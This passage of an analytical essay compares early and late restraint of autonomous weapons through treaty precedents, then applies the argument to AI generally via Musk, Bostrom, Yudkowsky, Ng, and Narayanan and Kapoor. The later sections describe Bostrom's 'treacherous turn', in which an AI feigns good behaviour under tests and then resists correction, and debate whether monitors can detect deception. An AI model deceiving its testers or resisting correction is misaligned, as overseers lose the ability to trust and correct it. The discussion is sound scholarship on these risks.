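The landmine and cluster munitions treaties refute the strong claim that restraint becomes impossible once a weapon is in service. They are weaker evidence against P2, which compares restraint before deployment with restraint after it. Both treaties came after decades of deaths and injuries that an earlier ban might have prevented, and the largest military powers joined neither. If we credit late restraint only for preventing later harm, its record on these weapons is respectable but well short of full success.

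The precedent also seems unlikely to carry over to autonomous weapons. A government that gives up mines can blow up its stockpile in front of witnesses, and would need factories to rebuild it. If it gives up autonomous drones, it might keep the same drones, have an operator choose the targets, and later restore the banned function with a software update. Victims would also be less useful as evidence, because an investigator who finds the wreckage may be unable to prove that no person chose the target. In these respects, autonomous weapons would be harder than mines to restrain after deployment, as P2 predicts.

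But P2 also requires early restraint to work better than late restraint, and the talks count against that. They started well before cheap autonomous drones were in general use and had the support of the Secretary-General and most governments, yet by the end of 2026 they had produced only a promise to draft something. Rivalry between military powers stopped them, and that rivalry existed before deployment and will continue after it. If rivalry is the main problem, the chance of success may be low both before and after deployment, and acting early helps less than the campaigners assumed.

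Some signs suggest that the chance is also falling. The United States voted for a modest resolution in 2023 and against a stronger one in 2026, and it now has a military command devoted to autonomous warfare. Five European states have gone back to a weapon they had renounced. A defender of P2 can read this as a door slowly closing, but the war in Ukraine could also explain it. The war has increased both the demand for autonomous drones and the distrust that makes treaties difficult, and it would have increased that distrust even if no autonomous drone had ever flown. The record to December 2026 therefore supports P2 only modestly, and it better supports the conclusion that starting early was not enough.

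## The case against an early ban

Early restraint achieves nothing if the weapons would do no grave harm, if nobody can yet write a sensible rule against them, or if states would ignore the rule. Critics of an early ban have made all three objections, which challenge premises P1, P3 and P4. Most of the critics still wanted some restraint. One of the best known supported a moratorium, and two others wanted legal standards in place before weapon designs became hard to change.

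### Would robots obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that using robots might reduce atrocities, which soldiers have committed throughout history. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology with some funding from the US Army, listed familiar causes of war crimes. Soldiers want revenge for dead comrades, many are young or badly trained, their orders may be unclear, and they often learn to think of the enemy as less than human. He thought it unrealistic to expect everyone under such strain to obey the law.

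A robot would lack some of these weaknesses. It need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is doubtful, whereas a soldier who waits may die. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It might have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources before firing. Arkin also hoped that robots would avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new evidence to what they already believe. He cited the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also record their crimes, which might deter them.

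Arkin argued that robots only had to behave better than soldiers, not perfectly, and that armies might then have a moral duty to use them. In his half of a printed debate, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he limited the claim to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter. He wanted armies to use the robots alongside soldiers in wars between states, where the robots would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency, and he wanted people to be able to override them.

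Arkin therefore called a preemptive ban premature. Like Christof Heyns, he preferred a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and researchers had found out whether the benefits were real. If they were not, he would accept a ban. He wanted to pause development as well as deployment, but he also wanted a vigorous research programme. This would be difficult in practice, because somebody would have to decide where research ends and development begins.

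His case depends on abilities that nobody had demonstrated when he made it. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he called the work "baby-steps". The unsolved problems he listed included telling targets apart in the field and recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded.

Software has since become much better at recognising objects, so the idea is more plausible than it was in 2013. But recognising a rifle is easier than judging whether the man holding it is about to surrender. No public trial appears to have compared robots with soldiers on such decisions in combat conditions, and the reports of autonomous strikes in Libya and Ukraine are too uncertain to replace one. Arkin's claim is still a hypothesis, and so is the opposite claim that machines will never meet the law's requirements. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013),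 Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman found no basis for such sweeping predictions about a young technology.

A robot that usually behaves better than a soldier might still occasionally do grave harm. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who has long supported a ban, explains why in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Complex systems sometimes behave in ways that no reasonable amount of testing would reveal. Each software correction can change the weapon's behaviour and require new tests, and a weapon that keeps learning in the field no longer exactly matches the version its makers tested. Greater intelligence can make a system more accurate at particular tasks but less predictable overall. A fault in shared software could also affect every copy of a weapon on the same day, whereas a frightened soldier endangers only the people nearby.

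Sauer also warns that two hostile systems could react to each other faster than people can intervene. Nobody could test this in advance, because neither side has access to the other's software. He compares the systems to stock-trading programs, whose interactions have already caused costly surprises.

Arkin's robots would do little about some of the campaigners' other fears. A dictator who wants to massacre civilians will not buy a robot programmed not to shoot them. Anderson and Waxman warn that "autonomous and unlawful is easy", while a lawful weapon for the most difficult environments is hard to build. Governments might also go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Anderson and Waxman reply that keeping war dangerous in order to deter politicians treats soldiers and civilians as hostages. That is a serious moral objection, but it does not show whether wars would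 become more common. If the number of wars doubled, a weapon that halved the civilian deaths in each war would leave the total unchanged.

Some of the benefits may not require autonomous weapons. Arkin suggested that software could advise soldiers on ethical decisions, and that a smarter cruise missile might decide when not to fire. A missile that can only call off an attack on a target that a person chose does not select its own targets, so a well-drafted ban would not cover it. Remotely controlled machines also offer, at least in part, the advantage of fighting without fear of being killed.

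Many supporters of a ban would object even if the weapons performed better, because they think a person should make any decision to kill a person. Anderson and Waxman answer that morality depends on how well the decision-maker behaves, whether human or machine. They expect people who have grown used to self-driving cars and robot surgery to agree. No battlefield trial could resolve this disagreement. Human Rights Watch (2016) concluded that only an absolute ban would deal with all the concerns about these weapons. That conclusion is easiest to defend if one of the concerns is a moral objection that no improvement in software could meet.

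### Rules written before the weapon is understood

An early rule may target the wrong thing, because its drafters have to guess how the weapon will develop. Anderson and Waxman warned that a hurried treaty on autonomous weapons could soon be obsolete, or so vague that it meant little. States have banned few weapons in advance. Some of those bans were too narrow, some lapsed, and at least one has held.

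In 1868 Russia invited other governments to St Petersburg to discuss a bullet that exploded on impact. Its designers had meant it to be used against ammunition wagons, but by 1867 a newer version could also explode inside a human body. Nineteen states signed a declaration renouncing explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. It applied only to wars among the signatories, which left Britain free to use the bullets in its colonies. In the 1890s British engineers in India produced the dum-dum, which expanded in the body without exploding. It caused terrible wounds, but the wording of the declaration did not prohibit it.

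The drafters had not foreseen the expanding dum-dum bullet, but their work helped other governments to ban it. Delegates at the Hague peace conference of 1899 argued that such bullets violated the spirit of the earlier promise, which Britain had accepted. Some delegates were probably also glad to deprive Britain of a useful weapon. The conference prohibited the bullets, and Britain had agreed to the ban by 1907, partly to protect its reputation.

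The same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, with much less success. Balloons of the time were very inaccurate, but delegates expected airships to improve, so they limited the ban to five years. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed a renewal. Britain had rejected the original ban but now wanted to extend it, because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Too few states agreed. An Italian airman dropped bombs on Libya in November 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

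The ban of 1899 covered balloons and "other methods of similar nature", so its wording could have caught the aeroplane. It failed because the commitment ran out as the weapon became useful, which makes the case better evidence against P4 than against P3. David Collingridge's test would favour rules that expire, because states can easily correct them, but this case shows that states can just as easily abandon them.

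Some scholars of the laws of war still see value in early rules that fail, because they think a rule should be judged by what later lawyers build on it as well as by its immediate effect. In 1907 the delegates who let the balloon ban lapse also prohibited attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase they added to cover attacks from the air. Jurists drafted fuller rules on air warfare in 1923. No government adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a 1963 judgment on the atomic bombs. States finally agreed on binding rules for attacks from the air in 1977.

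This is a reasonable reply to the demand that a first treaty get everything right. It is a weaker defence of P4, because air raids killed hundreds of thousands of civilians between the first rule and the effective one. Nobody can show that the 1977 rules needed the earlier failures, since the destruction of so many cities was by itself a strong argument for them. A first treaty also leads to a better one only if states can improve it, which is difficult in a forum that works by consensus.

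### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners against killer robots prefer another precedent, the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. CCW members adopted it on 13 October 1995, and it took effect on 30 July 1998. The ICRC's *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998) calls it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no one had yet deployed on the battlefield.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Most governments were not interested. Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that when Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most delegations thought the weapons were science fiction. The few delegations interested in acquiring such weapons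 blocked the proposal.

The Red Cross then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied the lasers, the injuries and the psychological effects of sudden blindness, partly to answer officials who said it was better to be blind than dead. Many officials also found it hard to accept that the law should limit what one soldier may do to another in battle. They were familiar with the aim of protecting civilians, but these lasers did not kill and could be aimed precisely.

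By then several countries had developed laser weapons. Britain had put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but did not use them. The United States was also about to manufacture a laser that fitted on an M16 rifle. It was mainly meant to disrupt enemy optical equipment, but it could blind people up to a kilometre away. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, promising in a brochure that it would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers.

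*Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that an American soldier lost the sight of an eye in the 1991 Gulf War after seeing a flash from an Iraqi bunker. The Red Cross described the soldier as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. This account doesn't make clear whether the device had been built to blind people, but it casts some doubt on the claim that nobody had ever used such a weapon.

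The United States was the main obstacle. Its military lawyers thought deliberately blinding soldiers was legal, and at the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, its delegation alone opposed any new protocol. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes. Press criticism followed, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July. After a high-level review, Perry announced on 1 September that the Pentagon prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. The army received orders to cancel the rifle-mounted laser in October, a week before states adopted the protocol.

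States agreed for several reasons. The Red Cross had circulated a brochure with a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which helped people picture an injury that hardly anyone had yet suffered from a laser. The Red Cross also warned that the weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. Its experts had estimated that rich countries would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. And armies could keep the lasers they valued most, which measured distances and guided bombs.

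The American delegation wanted to ban lasers "specifically designed" to blind, meaning that blinding was at least one of their functions. French diplomats took the phrase to mean that blinding was their only function. The final text resolved this by covering lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". It exempted accidental blinding by other military lasers, but required states to take all feasible precautions against it.

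The protocol also prohibits transferring blinding lasers to anyone else. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. States therefore accepted a ban without a system for checking compliance. Rebecca Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) reports that, twenty years later, no member had violated the protocol and no state had used the weapons in armed conflict.

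### How far the laser precedent goes

Crootof, an American law professor, does not think autonomous weapons would be as easy to ban. She combines her own study of past bans with another scholar's and lists twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. These include that the weapon is not very effective, that an alternative does the same job, that the rule is clear and narrow, and that other states can detect violations. She finds that only one condition, public campaigning, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

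Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ most in military value. An army without permanently blinding lasers can still dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily or shoot them, but an army without autonomous weapons may have nothing else that reacts quickly enough to a missile or keeps working without a radio link. States that agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 also knew exactly what they were giving up, whereas autonomy covers many uses that nobody has thought of yet.

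Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) acknowledges that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers would not have, and argues that this makes a ban more urgent. That argument supports P1, because a revolutionary weapon could do more harm, but it does not answer Crootof's doubts about P4. Military leaders will be more reluctant to give up a revolutionary weapon because of the same power that makes campaigners more anxious to ban it.

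High military value does not always prevent agreement, as Britain's change of mind about aircraft shows. A state may support a ban because it expects the weapon to help its rivals more. If cheap autonomous drones threatened expensive warships and tanks, the countries with the most warships and tanks might favour limits. So far, however, the leading military powers have mostly hoped to benefit from autonomy themselves.

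The laser case also casts some doubt on the campaigners' advice to act as early as possible. Sweden made no progress in 1973 and very little in 1986, when the weapons seemed imaginary. Doswald-Beck thought the products offered for sale in 1995 had helped by ending many governments' indifference. States agreed on a ban once they could see and describe the weapon, but before armies had bought it in quantity. If this case is typical, P3 becomes easier to satisfy as deployment approaches, but P4 becomes harder soon after deployment, as the weapon becomes entrenched. The best period for a treaty may be short, and diplomats may recognise it only in hindsight.

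### Why states might not keep a ban

Anderson and Waxman's main practical objection is that autonomy will arrive in small steps. They describe a robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it looks for enemy weapons and a soldier decides whether to fire. The next version attacks unless the soldier vetoes the attack. A later one asks permission only when it expects more than a certain amount of civilian harm. If the enemy jams the radio link, engineers may make the robot work without it. Each change is a modest response to a military problem, so states will struggle to agree on which one a treaty should forbid.

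The objection is sound as a warning about negotiations, but the law can still draw a line when change is gradual. Under the Pentagon's own definition, the robot becomes an autonomous weapon in the second version, when the soldier is only "on the loop". It is harder to judge whether the soldier's veto is meaningful if there are only two seconds to use it. Lawmakers often set limits on things that vary gradually, such as driving speed, though an army can hide how long its operators had to think more easily than drivers can hide their speed.

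Anderson and Waxman also expected the countries most likely to develop the weapons to be the least interested in a ban. Other countries might sign and cheat, particularly because civilian industry would keep developing much of the technology. Their forecast about participation has held up well, since Russia and the United States blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty in November 2026. They further objected that a ban would lose potential benefits, especially if it covered research. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they called it "especially pernicious" to stop research before anyone knew what it might offer. Human Rights Watch would forbid only work that is explicitly intended for autonomous weapons or has no other possible use, which would leave most robotics research untouched.

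Yet they wanted governments to act before designs became "hardened" and difficult to change, which is P2 in slightly different words. They proposed that the United States develop strict legal reviews and good practices for its own weapons, explain them publicly, and persuade other countries to adopt similar standards. These standards could change with the technology, and they would make it diplomatically harder to sell weapons designed without regard for civilians.

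This proposal is easier to start than a treaty because no other state can veto it, but it is vulnerable to cheating, much as a treaty is. Anderson and Waxman predicted that somebody would soon sell a weapon that fires at whoever is shooting but cannot detect nearby civilians. A seller who would ignore a treaty has even less reason to respect American good practice. The plan also requires the United States to be open about its weapons, and Anderson and Waxman admitted that its officials are naturally inclined towards secrecy.

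### Checking a weapon's software

Wallach wants a ban, but his account of the problem is in some ways more discouraging. He writes that lethal autonomy "is not a weapon system" but a set of features that engineers can add to many, perhaps all, weapons. Arms control has traditionally dealt with things that inspectors can count or measure, such as a missile's range, location and number of warheads, but a permitted robot may differ from a forbidden one only by a few lines of code or the position of a switch.

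To check that a drone factory is complying with a ban on autonomous attacks, an inspector would need to read the drones' software. The owner will want to keep it secret because an enemy could use it to find weaknesses. The inspector would then have to confirm that the finished drones run the same software. Even a perfect inspection would show only what the drones could do that day, since a later update could add the banned feature.

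The problem is worse when a weapon can use similar software for legitimate purposes. A drone that stays locked on a target chosen by its operator already needs to recognise vehicles, so letting it choose a vehicle itself may require little new equipment. Wallach therefore expects inspections to be extremely difficult and costly, and doubts that military planners will accept limits unless they can be sure that others are complying.

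One answer is to rely on stigma, as the laser ban does. Human Rights Watch argues that a clear prohibition puts pressure even on states that refuse to join it. Such pressure can work without inspectors, but somebody still has to discover the violation, and a drone's wreckage is much weaker evidence of one than an eye burned by a laser. Stigma is likely to be stronger against open policies, such as advertising or officially adopting a weapon that hunts people, than against secret use.

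Another option is to focus on autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross would ban. Sauer mentions an agreement to use autonomous weapons only against equipment as a possible compromise. More governments might accept this rule because it would still allow naval air defences. Some violations would also be easier to spot. If small explosive drones repeatedly killed people in open fields, they would clearly not be targeting tanks. But investigators would still have to show that no operator chose the victims. The rule would also allow attacks on vehicles with people inside, the weakness Noel Sharkey saw in letting machines target only machines.

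Some arms control specialists would check attacks instead of weapons. Armies would keep a record of each attack, including the images the operator saw, the order to fire and the time of both. To protect military secrets, a state could keep the record and give an international body only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from it. If the attack were later disputed, the state would hand over the record. Investigators could then recompute the code, which would be different if the record had been changed.

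Such records would make it harder to invent a human decision afterwards, but they would not show that the operator understood the images or had time to refuse unless investigators looked closely at the timing. A state could also leave an attack out of the system and deny having made it, or blame a lost file on enemy action. The method would do little about armed groups that had signed no agreement. It would work best among states that want to prove they are obeying the rule, and it would let them do so without opening their software to rivals.

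### Limits on types of weapon

A middle position already existed in 2009, well before the campaign began. It rested on a forecast that unmanned vehicles could largely replace soldiers within one or two decades and would become more autonomous as they did. On this view, states should deal with the new dangers before the weapons spread widely, but an outright ban would probably fail and might not even be desirable. The proposal was to ban particular types of offensive automatic weapon and make special provisions for defensive ones.

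The forecast now looks too bold, since armies still depend heavily on soldiers seventeen years later. But the policy doesn't depend on the forecast. Someone can accept the too-late argument and still prefer a few narrow prohibitions, because states are more likely to keep a rule that leaves them the weapons they value. The laser protocol followed this approach. "Offensive" is hard to define, and the open letter of 2015 also left it unexplained. Limits on targets, places and length of operation may be clearer than a distinction between attack and defence.

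Wallach suggests some bans that most governments could accept. He argues that no state should want an autonomous system that can launch nuclear weapons, and he would also forbid weapons that can change their own programming. But he would use these cases to win support for a broad ban with exceptions. Weapons that shoot down missiles would be exempt from the start, and states could later add other exceptions, perhaps including one for robots that protect refugees. Any state that wanted an exception would have to show that people could control the weapon and that someone would be accountable for its mistakes.

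A list of banned types and a broad ban with exceptions could permit the same weapons when states signed them. But under a list, an army could use a newly invented autonomous weapon until other states agreed to prohibit it, while under Wallach's plan it would have to wait until they agreed to allow it.

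## The argument applied to AI in general

Wallach's plan would require an army to get permission before using a new kind of autonomous weapon. In July 2017 Elon Musk asked American politicians for a similar rule covering all artificial intelligence. Companies would pause until regulators were satisfied that a system was safe. His case for acting early resembled the campaigners' case about weapons, but he had a different danger in mind, and his rule would apply to companies rather than armies.

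### Musk and the governors

At a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island, Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk answered that they would do everything better than people, but he worried more about AI doing harm. He wanted governments to act before it did, because by the time they reacted it would be "too late" (NPR, 2017).

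In the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk said that governments usually regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened and the public has protested. Setting up an agency then takes years, he said, and companies resist it. He thought society could survive this delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because they harmed some people without threatening everyone, but he called AI a risk to civilisation.

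Musk added rivalry between companies to the concerns about slow recognition and entrenchment. He argued that companies have to build AI because a competitor that builds it first "will crush you". He wanted regulators to slow all of them down together, so that shareholders could not complain that one firm was falling behind. His case was easier than that of the campaigners against autonomous weapons, because a national government can order every company in its territory to pause, while no authority can order Russia and the United States to stop building a weapon. However, foreign companies could still carry on.

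Musk said that the public would not know how to respond to AI until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". He meant that the real danger seemed too abstract to frighten anyone. But the example supports his argument poorly, because robots shooting people in a street would be easy to see and a government could respond to them. Late regulation would be useless against failures that nobody notices in time or that nobody can reverse.

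Some of the governors doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. Musk replied that the first step was for government to gain "insight" into the state of research. That is a modest request, and a government could easily drop the effort if it proved unnecessary. The reply also suggests that Musk did not yet know what the detailed rules should be, which is the usual difficulty with P3, the premise that people know enough to write a well-aimed rule.

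### What AI researchers replied

Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, collected five replies for *Discover* magazine. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said Musk was distracting people from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He thought AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". But he wanted research on "AI guardians", which would monitor other AI systems and help keep them within the law.

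Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, wanted early rules for weapons but saw no hurry about superintelligence. He had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to be at least 50 years away, and he trusted safety researchers to have worked out the necessary safeguards by then. He agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating AI immediately, but he wanted them to begin with "the stupid AI we have today", including biased algorithms and killer robots.

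Martin Ford, who writes about automation, considered Musk's fear legitimate but probably 30 to 50 years early. He opposed immediate restrictions mainly because the United States was competing with China. He also predicted that within two decades AI would be used for cybercrime, cyberwarfare and autonomous security robots, none of which would require superintelligence. Fei-Fei Li, then director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said that machines have no values independent of human ones, much as Arthur Samuel had told Norbert Wiener in 1960.

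Walsh and Ford disputed when the danger would arrive more than whether it was real. If they were right about the timing, governments could wait. But Walsh's confidence also depended on researchers starting early enough to finish the safeguards, so even he thought somebody should be working on the problem in 2017.

### A system that resists correction

Musk argued that late regulation would be slow and costly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already explained how it might be impossible. He considered a system much more capable than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. If such a system had a goal its makers did not intend, it would have a reason to resist correction, as a system with almost any goal might.

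While an AI system is weak, it cannot stop its makers from correcting it. If a system with dangerous goals understands this, its best plan is to behave well, pass their tests and wait for more freedom. Good behaviour is then poor evidence of good goals, because a safe system would act the same way. Once the dangerous system is strong enough to resist correction, it no longer has any reason to cooperate, a change Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". The first serious failure could therefore be one that nobody is able to fix.

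This version of the too-late argument relies mainly on one of the five mechanisms, loss of control. It also involves an extreme recognition problem, since the system itself hides the danger. Speed and spread could make matters worse, but entrenchment is unnecessary, because people could be ready to switch the system off on its first day and still fail.

An autonomous weapon can do grave harm while working as its makers intended or through an ordinary fault. Bostrom's version of the argument depends on four steps: engineers build systems able to outwit the people supervising them, training leaves at least one such system with a harmful goal, tests fail to reveal that goal, and the system gains enough power to act on it before anyone intervenes. The argument about weapons doesn't depend on any of these steps. If each step had a one-half chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance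 of all four would be one in sixteen. That would be alarming for an outcome like human extinction, but nobody has measured any of the four probabilities.

It also makes early restraint harder to get right. Regulators who ban the wrong kind of drone can amend the ban after an accident, but Bostrom argues that whoever builds the first sufficiently capable system has to prevent a failure they have not yet seen.

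### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argued that people would not know when it was time to act. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do.

He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students completed a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone reported it 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke did so only 10% of the time. Everyone looks calm while checking how the others are reacting.

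Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave without looking foolish. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected many warning signs before AGI but none that would work like a fire alarm, because experts would always be able to argue about what each new achievement meant.

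Yudkowsky argued that even people close to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Researchers outside the leading project, Yudkowsky argued, have even less chance of foreseeing a breakthrough. They tend to judge how far off it is by how hard the work feels with their present tools, although the tools keep improving.

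He also tested the confidence of living experts. At a conference where a panel had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a new result raised the best Winograd score to about 70%.

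Yudkowsky's other evidence was a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. They estimated an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A randomly chosen group was asked instead when all occupations could be automated, and answered 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the forecasts were worth little. A reader pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about several specific jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. Even so, the forecasts were very sensitive to how the question was asked.

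These examples show that confident predictions of a long delay deserve little trust, but not that the delay will be short, since Yudkowsky chose cases in which the breakthrough came early. He acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" and been right. He concluded that waiting for a clear signal is a bad plan. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his warning that people who wait will not act "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

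Unlike Musk, Yudkowsky was mainly asking for research. He compared the situation to learning that aliens would land in thirty years, and said sensible people would at least spend a few hours looking for useful ways to prepare. Research is much easier to justify than a ban because it requires less sacrifice and stops nobody from using AI. His argument about alarms is therefore a stronger case for early research than for an early ban.

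People respond to fire alarms partly because they practiced in school drills. As a partial remedy, another reader suggested that AI researchers could likewise agree in advance on an achievement that would trigger action. AI companies later tried something similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and the safeguards that each requires. But OpenAI can change the levels, and its competitors don't have to act when one is reached.

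### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply to such worries in February 2015. He had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise the planet in hundreds of years and find it crowded, but it was "not productive to work on that right now".

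Despite the article's title, Ng was talking about the future of AI and hardly about weapons. He said AI might turn evil "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", but that he did not know how to work on something so distant. He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, the day after a Google program won the first game of its match against a champion Go player. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng did not object to committees studying the question but did not want to sit on one.

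His evidence was reasonable at the time. Translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had read a tiny fraction as much. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He also saw no path from the software of 2015 to sentience or consciousness. But a chess program can win without being conscious, and Bostrom's argument does not require a conscious machine either.

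The estimate of hundreds of years now looks far too long. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is one of the abilities a system would need to escape supervision. Ford's forecast that cybercrime would matter within twenty years has been much more accurate than his estimate of when the larger danger would arrive.

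Ng's other claim, that nobody could work productively on the problem, was also soon outdated. By 2017 Yudkowsky could cite several research agendas, including one from 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. AI companies now face practical versions of the problem every day. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models took about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

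None of this proves that an AI system will one day successfully resist correction. Ng was wrong about how soon the question would become practical, but there were other possible reasons not to worry. In the 2015 forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), one participant objected that people had not needed to prove fire safe before using it. Another replied that people on a planet covered entirely in dry forest should prove it safe first. The two disagreed about whether an accident would stay small enough for people to learn from it.

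### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that AI accidents will usually stay that small. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect people to remain in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

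Their case depends on a distinction between inventing a technology and using it. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, gives the example of legal research. A new language model is an invention, a better research tool built on it is an innovation, and the adoption of that tool by large numbers of law firms is diffusion. Inventions can come quickly, but diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work. After Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

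Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following this pattern. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious and give regulators time to respond.

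The argument also covers systems with harmful goals. A system has to do well at minor decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. A system that takes instructions too literally would therefore never reach a position of power.

Bostrom tries to answer this point with the treacherous turn, in which a deceptive system passes the early tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to look for deception. Banks, power stations and other likely targets can also have defences that do not depend on the model behaving well. The disagreement depends on whether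 detection methods will improve faster than the ability to evade them, and slow adoption by hospitals and law firms doesn't settle that.

They want governments to rely mainly on resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it wherever it arises. Examples include better cybersecurity, early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Resilience, like David Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, does not require accurate predictions. They also reject calculating the best policy from the probability of catastrophe, because such probabilities are personal guesses that vary enormously. This objection applies to the one-in-sixteen figure above and to any confident claim that the chance is close to zero.

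They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so controls would have to become increasingly intrusive. If everyone relied on a few models, a flaw in one could affect everybody. But they admit that although spreading AI widely makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, it would also make an uncontrollable system harder to contain.

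*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls part of this reasoning a non sequitur, since AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The criticism is fair, because slow adoption so far cannot show what would happen once a system could stop people from correcting it. The reply still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because a country that slows its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks will be worse off.

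Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly exclude military AI from their argument because it involves secret capabilities and a different kind of competition. Someone can therefore accept their argument about hospitals and law firms and still support an early ban on autonomous weapons. They added in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. For deliberate misuse, safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

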